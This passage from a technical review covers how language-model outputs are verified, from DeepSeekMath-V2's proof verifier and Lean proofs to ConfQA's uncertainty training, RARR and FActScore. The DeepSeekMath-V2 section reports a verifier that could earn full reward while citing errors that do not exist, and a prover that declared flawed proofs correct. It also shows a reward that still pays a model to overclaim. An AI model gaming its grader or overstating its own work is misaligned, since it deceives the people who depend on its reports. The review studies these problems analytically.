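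DeepSeekMath-V2 followed in November 2025. In 2026, mathematicians set ten unpublished problems from their own research for a challenge called First Proof. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first said an internal model had solved six, then withdrew its claim to one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

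| Test | System | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI experimental model | 35/42 | three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| IMO 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 83.3% (five of six problems) | experts, for DeepSeek |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 73.8% | experts, for DeepSeek |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 118/120; best human score 90 | experts, for DeepSeek |
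| First Proof, February 2026 | OpenAI internal model | probably at least 5 of 10 | OpenAI's own estimate |

None of these scores came from a contest's official judges. DeepSeek's three contests also took place months before the model came out, so solutions were already online. Even allowing for both problems, the gap between 30% and 83% is too large to dismiss, and the USAMO scores no longer describe what leading models can do.

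### A verifier that grades whole proofs

DeepSeek replaced the check on the final answer with a second model, the verifier, which reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small gaps gets 0.5 and a fatally flawed one gets 0. To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs for them and had experts score a sample. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

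This reward has the same flaw it was meant to fix, because it depends on the verifier's final score and not on the reasoning behind it. A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0, but cites an error that isn't there, receives the full reward. The researchers therefore trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the same meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

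The model that writes the proofs also had to learn to judge them. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They changed its reward to

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of self-assessment)

The accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the model's score for its own proof and the verifier's. The meta-verifier rates the quality. If it gives full marks, the rewards are:

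| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that admits its proof has failed receives a reward of 0.24, compared with 0 if it claims success. Repairing the proof brings a much larger reward, so the model does best to look for gaps and close them before it finishes. Unlike the RLCR reward, this reward doesn't encourage accurate probabilities. The penalty grows with the absolute difference between the claimed and actual scores rather than its square, so a model that thinks its proof has a 70% chance of scoring 1 and a 30% chance of scoring 0 maximizes its expected reward by claiming a 1.

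As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled examples. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no run found a genuine fault, the proof got a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

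On the hardest contest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and assesses each one 64 times, for 4,096 assessments in all. It pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight assessments, preferably ones that found faults, and writes a new proof from every pair. It repeats this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 assessments.

The expert grades are the best evidence that the method works. Shao and colleagues also report that DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but they graded those proofs with their own verifier, which DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well on. Their experiments also don't isolate the effect of rewarding honest self-assessment. Even repeated runs of a trained verifier can miss an error if they all make the same mistake.

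### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof avoids that risk. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from theorems already proved. A Lean proof of problem 2 would begin with an unspecified P that meets the stated conditions. The checker would reject Flash-Thinking's second step, because those conditions don't imply that the roots are 1, 2, 3 and so on.

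The drawback is that proofs must be translated into a formal language. Petrov and colleagues point out that a small error can make Lean reject an otherwise valid proof, and that formal languages make little use of a model's skill with ordinary prose.

Lean also checks only the theorem as someone has written it in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, explains that a person must still judge whether the Lean statement matches the intended conjecture. Flash-Thinking's argument, slightly adapted, is a valid proof that the roots of P can't all be positive real numbers. If a translator wrote this weaker theorem in Lean and labelled it "problem 2", Lean would accept the proof.

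OpenAI's 2026 releases of mathematical results differed in how completely the proofs were formally checked. In August, the company published ten results on open problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from OpenAI, says that the model formalised every argument in Lean. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, drawn from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises Lean versions of only "many of the proofs", with more to follow. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

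The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims and hypotheses, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. A wrong sign is easy to overlook in a long manuscript, but a Lean proof that depended on one would not compile.

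Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one was formally verified.

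Even with a complete set of Lean proofs, mathematicians would still have to work out whether a result is new or important, and what the idea behind it is. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

### Checking steps outside mathematics

A proof checker needs no evidence about the world, because a proof depends only on the axioms and its own text, but factual claims have to be checked against such evidence. Someone could assume in Lean that Mount Everest is 3,000 metres high and validly derive that it is lower than Mont Blanc. Lean would accept the derivation even though the assumed height is false.

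*Position: Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need formal checks because language models hallucinate. These checks could help with the part of an agent's work that follows rules. For example, a program could prove that a hotel booking covers the conference dates in the agent's notes, but not that those dates are right.

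Step-by-step checking can still work if the model is given the evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification*, trained models to decide whether a table supports or refutes a claim. The model interprets the claim and divides the task into smaller ones. For each subtask, it picks out the relevant cells, reasons about them and notes the result. It then combines the results into a verdict.

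Suppose a table gives a company's revenue as 100, 110 and 132 in three successive years, and the claim is that growth slowed. The model finds the revenue row, reads the three values, calculates growth of 10% and then 20%, and rejects the claim. A reader can check each step against the table.

The researchers fine-tuned several models on 350 examples of such reasoning. The table compares one of them, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with GPT-4o, which received no such training but reasoned step by step. SciTab is an older test, and the other four come from the researchers' own test.

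| Subject of the tables | DeepSeek 7B before | DeepSeek 7B after | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTab (computer science) | 58.5% | 59.2% | 55.1% |
| Machine learning | 63.0% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Materials science | 59.0% | 75.9% | 85.8% |
| Medicine | 54.1% | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| Finance | 63.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The gains of 17 to 23 points on the new tests are large for so few examples, though some of the gain may come from practice at the task rather than from the smaller steps. The gain on SciTab was under one point. According to the paper's abstract, the trained model outperforms GPT-4o, but among these five tests it does so only on SciTab. GPT-4o also wrote the claims in the new tests, which people then checked, and having written them may have made them easier for GPT-4o to judge.

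Guessing is right about half the time because there are only two possible verdicts. Only the verdict is scored, so a model that reads the wrong row but still rejects a false claim gets full credit.

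## ConfQA: deciding when to look a fact up

Retrieving evidence for every question takes time and money. Adaptive Retrieval, the system tested on PopQA, searched only when a question's subject had few page views. The Meta study *ConfRAG* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's confidence instead. Its model, ConfQA, is trained to reply that it is unsure when it doesn't know a fact, and in the complete system, also called ConfRAG, that reply triggers a search.

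### Stated confidence before training

A simpler rule, which would need no training, is to ask the model for its confidence and search when the number is low. Huang and colleagues tested this on six models from the Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. The models' stated confidence mostly rose with accuracy, but it was too high. On CRAG, a set of questions for testing retrieval systems, Llama 3.1 70B was right only 33% of the time when it stated 80% confidence.

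That 47-point gap is for one group of answers, not an average over all of them. When the same model answered CRAG without stating its confidence, it was right on about 70% of the questions it attempted, so when it did state its confidence, it probably put most answers above 80%. Overconfidence was worse on SimpleQA, which often asks for minor details about fairly well-known subjects, such as the month a Windows service pack came out.

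The researchers also asked each question 20 times and used the share of attempts that gave the most common answer as the confidence. This measure was usually better calibrated, but 20 attempts can easily take more resources than the search they are meant to avoid.

### Training the model to reply that it is unsure

1. **Write the questions.** The researchers generated 3,000 questions from DBpedia, a public knowledge graph. Each asks for one attribute of one subject, and popular, middling and obscure subjects get 1,000 questions each.
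2. **Let the model answer.** Llama 3.1 70B answers from memory. The prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident and otherwise to reply "I am unsure about the answer".
3. **Mark the answers.** The larger Llama 3.1 405B compares each answer with DBpedia.
4. **Choose the training target.** If the model was right, the target is the correct answer. If not, the target is "I am unsure about the answer".
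5. **Fine-tune.** The model makes one pass through the examples, with the same instruction in the prompt. Longer training led to overfitting.

The training examples contain almost no facts that are new to the model, because the target answer states a fact only when the model could already answer correctly. This avoids the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a model on unfamiliar facts.

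The table shows the percentages of right, declined and wrong answers. The IMDb questions are about films, and the 642 CRAG questions have answers that don't change over time.

| | Llama 3.1 70B: right / declined / wrong | ConfQA: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52.0 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 31.5 / 63.3 / 5.2 |
| IMDb | 44.8 / 34.2 / 21.0 | 32.5 / 63.3 / 4.2 |
| SimpleQA | 20.0 / 44.1 / 35.9 | 4.9 / 93.1 / 2.1 |
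| CRAG | 58.7 / 15.6 / 25.7 | 39.4 / 56.2 / 4.4 |

Wrong answers fell to about 5% or less on every test, although all the training questions came from DBpedia. Right answers also fell sharply. On DBpedia, ConfQA's share of wrong answers was 20.8 percentage points lower than the original model's, but its share of right answers was also 20.5 percentage points lower, so the two models would score almost the same if each error lost one point. If each error lost three points, ConfQA would score 15.9 and the original model −26.0.

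A low share of wrong answers across all questions also doesn't mean that the answers a model gives are reliable. On SimpleQA, ConfQA answered only 7% of the questions, and about 30% of those answers were wrong. On CRAG, by contrast, 90% of its answers were right.

### Which parts of the training matter

The researchers changed one part of the method at a time. Except where noted in the table, the prompt at test time included the instruction to answer only if confident.

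| | DBpedia right | DBpedia wrong | CRAG right | CRAG wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfQA | 31.5% | 5.2% | 39.4% | 4.4% |
| Instruction alone, no training | 47.0% | 26.2% | 57.5% | 20.2% |
| No instruction during training | 36.0% | 13.8% | 46.0% | 9.8% |
| No instruction at test time | 49.0% | 17.5% | 57.0% | 23.4% |
| Training questions from MMLU | 8.2% | 2.0% | 7.0% | 0.3% |
| Correct answer as the target for every question | 48.0% | 49.2% | 53.7% | 32.1% |

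On DBpedia, the instruction had little effect on the untrained model but a large effect after training. A developer without a search engine could leave the instruction out, and the trained model would still keep nearly all the right answers while giving fewer wrong ones.

Training on MMLU's exam questions made the model decline to answer almost every question. Huang and colleagues suspect that MMLU's mixture of facts and reasoning lowered the model's confidence overall. Training it on the correct answer to every question, including those it had got wrong, nearly doubled its errors on DBpedia, which agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding.

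IDK, a stricter method from earlier work, keeps an answer only if the model also gives it consistently, which here means in at least four of five attempts. It cut wrong answers on DBpedia to 1.5%, but it also cut correct answers to 17.0%.

The results carry over less well to smaller models. After the same training, Qwen2.5 7B still gave wrong answers to about 13% of the questions on both IMDb and SimpleQA. Gemma 3 4B's errors on SimpleQA fell from 94.2% to 2.5%, but it then answered only 0.2% of the questions correctly.

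### The combined system

ConfRAG sends every question about changing facts, such as a share price, straight to a search. For other questions, it starts ConfQA and a search at the same time. If ConfQA answers, the system cancels the search and returns that answer. If ConfQA is unsure, the system waits for the search, and ordinary Llama 3.1 70B answers from the results.

| | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | Median time | CRAG right | CRAG wrong | Median time |
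|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 20.0% | 35.9% | 0.48 s | 58.7% | 25.7% | 0.48 s |
| Always search | 78.1% | 10.5% | 1.90 s | 61.1% | 23.8% | 1.90 s |
| ConfRAG | 77.2% | 11.5% | 1.80 s | 62.3% | 23.5% | 1.28 s |

ConfRAG was about as accurate as searching every time, and on CRAG it was a third faster. It saved little time on SimpleQA because ConfQA expressed uncertainty about nearly every question.

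The paper gives two figures for the lookups saved, "over 30%" in the abstract and 5–19% in the text, without explaining the difference. ConfQA answered 37% of the questions itself on each of DBpedia and IMDb, 44% on CRAG and 7% on SimpleQA. These shares average 31%, which matches the abstract. However, the system starts a search for every question, so it is more certain to reduce waiting time than search fees.

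The abstract also reports accuracy above 95% "in ideal case", which assumes that a search always leads to the right answer. On CRAG, subtracting ConfQA's own answers from the system's totals suggests that only about 41% of the questions it passed to the search got a right answer and 34% got a wrong one. Better search would help much more there than better confidence estimates. The tests used only questions whose answers don't change, so they don't show how well the system would recognise a question about changing facts.

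### What a missed lookup and a needless lookup cost

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right from memory and 40 wrong. A lookup always gives the right answer but carries a penalty of 1, and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 5. The model is confident about 50 questions and unsure about the other 50, which the system looks up. If five of the confident answers are wrong, the system has missed five lookups, and each adds a penalty of 5 instead of 1. The system also looks up 15 questions the model would have got right, and each adds an unnecessary penalty of 1.

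| Rule | Lookups | Wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| Always look up | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Look up when unsure, 5 confident errors | 50 | 5 | 75 |
| Look up when unsure, 20 confident errors | 50 | 20 | 150 |

In the last row, confident answers are wrong 40% of the time, just like the rest, so confidence carries no information and the rule does worse than always searching. In general, trusting confident answers pays only if the share of them that are wrong is below

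cost of a lookup / cost of a wrong answer

which is 1/5, or 20%, in this example. By that standard, ConfQA's confident answers would be worth trusting on CRAG (10% wrong) and DBpedia (14%), but not on SimpleQA (30%).

The rule therefore depends on self-calibration. With these costs, a system should skip the search only when the model's answer has at least an 80% chance of being right. A system that relied on Llama's stated confidence of 80% on CRAG, where its true accuracy was 33%, would have saved 1 unit per skipped search but lost an average of 0.67 × 5 = 3.35 units to errors. The right cut-off also depends on the costs, and would rise to 95% if an error cost 20 units. ConfQA gives only an answer or an unsure reply, so a developer can't adjust the cut-off as freely as with the numerical confidence of Xie and colleagues' repaired model.

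Real lookups sometimes fail, which lowers the break-even confidence. If 10% of searches led to a wrong answer, it would fall from 80% to 70% in the example. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search raised accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 points, but that models often answered from the snippets on the results page. Those answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

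Besides wasting time, a needless search can make the answer worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a request for two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. GPT-4o-mini pointed out that dragons are mythical when it answered without search. With search, it found descriptions of the rat's predators, answered what eats the rat instead, and invented some predators.

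### When commercial models choose to search

Assistants with a search tool already decide when to look a fact up. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025. As far as the researchers knew, the models' training data ended before those days. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and only 1% of the general-knowledge ones.

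Mistral Small searched for only 39 of 191 news questions, but answered 38 of those 39 correctly. On 90 of the 152 questions it didn't search for, it chose "not enough information". It often recognised that it lacked the answer, but didn't use the tool that could have supplied it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) proposes testing these two abilities separately, by first asking an agent whether it needs a tool and then checking whether it acts accordingly.

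Some of the models' good decisions about when to search came from the wording of the questions. More than half of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", while only one general question did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan score each model by the share of news questions for which it searched and answered correctly, minus roughly the share for which it failed to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83–0.85 on questions with a clue and 0.57–0.58 on those without.

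The comparison between products is rough. The researchers ran each question once and later found that GPT-5 mini had never received their instruction to search only when necessary. The questions were also either very easy or nearly impossible to answer from memory, so the results don't show how models handle the obscure but unchanging facts that ConfQA was trained on.

### KnowSelf: deciding at every step

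An agent faces the same decision many times in one task. Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, trained agents to choose at each step between acting at once, rethinking and fetching outside knowledge. Their method, KnowSelf, builds its training examples from tasks with a known correct sequence of actions:

- If the agent's first action is correct, the example contains only that action.
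- If it is wrong but the agent corrects it after a prompt to think again, the example contains the wrong action, a marker for reflection, the new reasoning and the correct action.
- If the second attempt is also wrong, the example contains a marker for knowledge, a relevant rule from a small knowledge base and the correct action.

In one example from Qiao and colleagues, the agent has to put a clean egg in a microwave and has just found an egg in a fridge. It should take the egg. If the agent instead closes the fridge and, on reflection, looks for a clean egg in a drawer, the example supplies the rule to find an object first and then clean it.

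The agent first imitates these examples, then goes through preference training with its own mistakes as the rejected responses. When the trained agent writes the knowledge marker, the system selects a rule and adds it to the input.

The table gives average scores for agents based on Llama 3.1 8B in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The number in brackets is the share of actions for which the agent received outside knowledge.

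| | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, trained by trial and error | 78.4 (0%) | 63.9 (0%) |
| KnowAgent, knowledge at every step | 75.4 (100%) | 61.8 (100%) |
| KnowSelf | 84.3 (15%) | 67.1 (17%) |

The scores imply that ALFWorld had 134 test tasks, so KnowSelf solved eight more of them than ETO. A version of KnowSelf that received knowledge at every step did worse than the version that received it selectively. Reflection without knowledge did better than knowledge without reflection, so many of the agent's mistakes did not come from missing information.

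KnowSelf and ConfQA both base their training labels on the model's errors, but KnowSelf lets the model try again before fetching anything. ConfQA has no such step, although Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps models recall many facts that they can't recall directly. KnowSelf's evidence is narrower, covering two simulated environments and models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers measured task success rather than calibration.

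Newer methods use reinforcement learning to train models to decide when to search. *SAAS* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final answer teaches agents to search too much, both for facts they could supply without searching and after they have found enough evidence. It compares attempts with search switched on and off to estimate what the model can answer alone, then penalises needless searches. *MetaRAG* (2026) checks the model's confidence that it can answer after each search, and trains it to act on that confidence.

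### How search and code change confidence

A search changes a model's confidence as well as its information, and an agent that becomes too sure after one search may stop too early. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared search with running code. It tested Qwen2.5 3B without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings, so a lower number is better.

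| Tool and test | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, even when it doesn't answer the question. The model may then treat having searched as a reason to trust its answer.

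The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the task, because the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics. Confidence also started higher in mathematics, so it had more room to fall. Even with code, the model was 87–89% confident in its wrong answers. The paper describes the search tool as web search, but the trained model's accuracy matches its accuracy in the main experiment, which used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. No model in the study had more than 7 billion parameters.

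Other work suggests that the effect of search varies with the subject. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, found that search helped with economics and sport but was often useless or harmful for politics and for science and technology. It also cites a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions. Agents can be overconfident in other tasks too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues report that some agents that succeeded at 22% of their tasks put their chance of success at 77%. Asking an agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

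Xuan and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by changing the reward. Under RLCR's reward, a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong one, so a model loses little by failing and admitting it. Their version adds a bonus for being right. With equal weights β on its two confidence terms, it simplifies to

R = (1 + β)y − β(q − y)²

where y is again the outcome (1 or 0) and q the stated confidence. The model still does best by stating its true chance of being right, but any right answer now earns at least 1 and any wrong one at most 0. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 3B on Natural Questions, with search.

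| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Xuan and colleagues' version | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

RLCR gave by far the best confidence scores but halved the accuracy, whereas in Damani and colleagues' work it lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by only about a point. The new reward kept the accuracy and removed some of the overconfidence. An ECE of 0.30 is still too high for a system to use the stated confidence directly as the probability that an answer is right.

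## RARR: checking an answer against sources and correcting it

ConfRAG decides whether to search before the user sees an answer. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google system that starts from an answer the model has already written. It looks for sources that support or contradict each claim, then edits whatever disagrees with them. The name stands for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision, where attribution means linking a statement to a source that supports it. RARR works from the finished text alone, so it can correct the output of any model.

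### Correcting one wrong date

Suppose a model writes this about an imaginary bridge: "The Velmer Bridge opened in 1931. Ruth Hale designed it. It is 420 metres long." The bridge actually opened in 1934, and the other two claims are true.

1. **Write questions.** PaLM, a large Google model, reads the text and writes questions that would test it: when the bridge opened, who designed it and how long it is. The system runs this step three times and pools the questions, in case one attempt misses a claim.
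2. **Retrieve evidence.** For each question, the system takes five pages from Google Search, cuts them into passages of four sentences and keeps the most relevant passage. Here it finds a newspaper article that dates the opening to May 1934, an encyclopedia entry that names Hale, and a council page that gives the length as 420 metres.
3. **Test agreement.** PaLM works out the answer that the text implies and the answer that the passage implies, then compares them. The dates disagree. The designer and the length match.
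4. **Edit.** PaLM runs this step only for the date. It first picks out the words that need changing, then rewrites the text with "1934" in place of "1931". The system rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or more than half of the text.
5. **List the sources.** The user gets the corrected text and up to five passages, which the system selects to cover as many of the questions as possible.

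Searching with questions works better than searching for the model's own sentences, which tends to turn up pages that repeat them. For example, one text claimed that California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article with the same claim, while a search for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

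The agreement test prevents needless edits. Without it, the system replaced "ocean currents" with "ballast water" in a sentence about how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef. The passage it relied on was about invasive species in general and didn't contradict the original.

### Measuring support and preservation

Gao and colleagues use two measures. One is attribution, the share of sentences that human raters judge to be fully supported by the listed passages. In the example, it rises from 2/3 to 1.

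A system could get a perfect attribution score by replacing the answer with the text of a web page, which supports itself. The researchers therefore also measure how much of the original survives:

preservation = intent × max(1 − edits/length, 0)

Intent is 1 if raters think the revision fully keeps the original's purpose, and 0 otherwise. Edits are single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions, and length is the number of characters in the original. The bridge text has 79 characters and RARR changes one, so preservation is 1 − 1/79 = 0.99. Deleting the whole first sentence would also raise attribution to 1, but preservation would then be at most 0.57.

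The table compares RARR with two earlier systems on three kinds of text.

| | EFEC | LaMDA | RARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers: attribution | 35.4% → 48.3% | 18.3% → 30.4% | 35.4% → 43.4% |
| Factual answers: preservation | 10.4% | 21.1% | 83.1% |
| Reasoning: attribution | 24.5% → 51.7% | 15.8% → 27.0% | 24.5% → 31.5% |
| Reasoning: preservation | 3.8% | 33.7% | 84.6% |
| Conversation: attribution | 13.2% → 48.7% | 16.0% → 27.1% | 13.2% → 28.3% |
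| Conversation: preservation | 23.7% | 12.0% | 78.1% |

EFEC raises attribution most, often by cutting a passage down to one sentence. RARR has the best harmonic mean of attribution and preservation on all three kinds of text because it keeps far more of the original. But more than half of the sentences in its factual answers still lack full support. When the researchers edited 30 such answers by hand until every sentence had support, they preserved 88% of the text, so a better system could raise attribution much further while keeping most of the original.

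RARR's edits raised the accuracy of the factual answers by about 5%. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 2.6% across the three systems. In one text, the reasoning was that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand, so he needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged.

### When the search finds nothing

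RARR edits a claim only if a passage contradicts it. If no page gave the length of the Velmer Bridge, RARR would leave "420 metres" in the text whether or not it was true. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to keep claims it can't support, including some that are false.

A system can instead delete such claims. *Trustful LLMs* (Zhu and Mandivarapu, 2024) describes a method for answering questions about Microsoft products. The method converts the answer and the retrieved documents into triples such as (Microsoft 365 Business Basic, is, $7.2 per user per month). If the subject of a triple doesn't appear in the documents, the method deletes the sentence. If the subject appears but another part is wrong, it replaces that part.

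With Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, this method raised GPT-4's average rating of how well the documents supported the answers from 3.72 to 5.00 out of 5. It does this partly by removing whatever the documents don't mention, which was 18% of the people, products and other items named in the answers. The rating doesn't measure how many of the deleted statements were true. Deletion is sensible when the documents are a complete price list, but on an obscure subject it could remove a lot of true information.

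### FActScore and SAFE: smaller claims and wider sources

A sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compute

FActScore = supported facts / all facts

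with Wikipedia as the source. "Ruth Hale, a Scottish engineer, designed the bridge in 1929" contains four facts: her nationality, her profession, her role and the date. If only the date is wrong, the score is 0.75, while a measure that requires the whole sentence to be right gives 0. Splitting also has to make each fact understandable on its own. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) replaces pronouns with names, so "Ruth Hale designed it" would become "Ruth Hale designed the Velmer Bridge".

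Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check them, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Where two freelancers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88–96% of the facts. To avoid this expense, the researchers built automatic estimators that use a language model to check whether each fact is true. The table compares the estimated scores with the human ones.

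| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT from memory | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA 7B with passages and a second test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

When ChatGPT judged claims from memory, it approved so many false ones that InstructGPT's score almost doubled. Giving it Wikipedia passages removed most of this error. The paper's abstract reports an error rate below 2%, but achieving that rate requires choosing the best estimator for each system. The LLaMA estimator is very accurate for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but its score for Perplexity AI is about 10 points too low. These errors are in the average score, so wrong approvals and wrong rejections can cancel out.

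Biographies of little-known people were much less accurate. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in pretraining text to 16% for the rarest. Perplexity AI's score fell by half, even though it searches the web. Wikipedia's gaps may explain part of the decline. The researchers examined 30 of Perplexity AI's claims that raters had marked unsupported. Seven were errors that raters found by reading the whole page, often because the page didn't mention something it would have if the claim were true. Another three were mistakes by the raters, typically because the fact wasn't on the person's page.

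Wei and colleagues' Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE, 2024) still checks atomic facts, but uses a search engine instead of a fixed source. According to Bang and colleagues, it used GPT-3.5 and Google Search. A search engine covers more subjects and more recent events, but it can return unreliable pages.

*FactAlign* (2024) followed SAFE's procedure but searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. Its counts of supported facts correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's, and its counts of unsupported facts at 0.82. The weaker correlation for unsupported facts makes sense, since a true statement may be missing from Wikipedia but appear elsewhere on the web.

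The SAFE paper also introduces a new score, F1@K. FActScore ignores how much a text covers, so a biography with only one supported fact can score 100%. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, just as Luo and colleagues' score is of accuracy and helpfulness. K is the expected number of supported facts. With K = 100, an answer with ten facts, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.10, so it scores only 0.18.

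### How often current verifiers are wrong

Verifiers still make many mistakes even when they have the right document. In LLM-AggreFact, a public test, they must judge whether a given document supports a claim. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports a score of 79.5, statistically tied with the best published system. The score weights accuracy on supported and unsupported claims equally, and with that weighting the best verifiers misjudge about one claim in five. GauntletScore's method splits each claim into parts, has more than one independent checker assess each part, and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree.

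Outside a test, the verifier also has to find the document. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 with the same claims and instructions but three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages found by matching words | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| The test's own reference evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

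On AVeriTeC, the model judged only four more claims correctly with the reference evidence than from memory, but it got 27 more wrong with the retrieved passages. The samples are small, word matching is a basic way to search, and the model may have learned about some of these claims in training. Still, the result shows that a strong model can do much worse with poor evidence than with none.

Verifiers are also more reliable when they confirm a claim than when they reject one. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), people reviewed labels from VeriScore, the web-based checker that Luo and colleagues used to train Calibration-Aware Generation. When two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The researchers chose a balanced sample, so these rates may differ on ordinary text.

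The choice of verifier can therefore change how inaccurate a system appears. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two methods to check 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, labelled 28.8% unsupported, and a general language model labelled 11.0% unsupported. Both methods labelled 8.7% unsupported, and at least one did so for 31.1%. The true rate could lie outside this range if both methods make the same mistakes.

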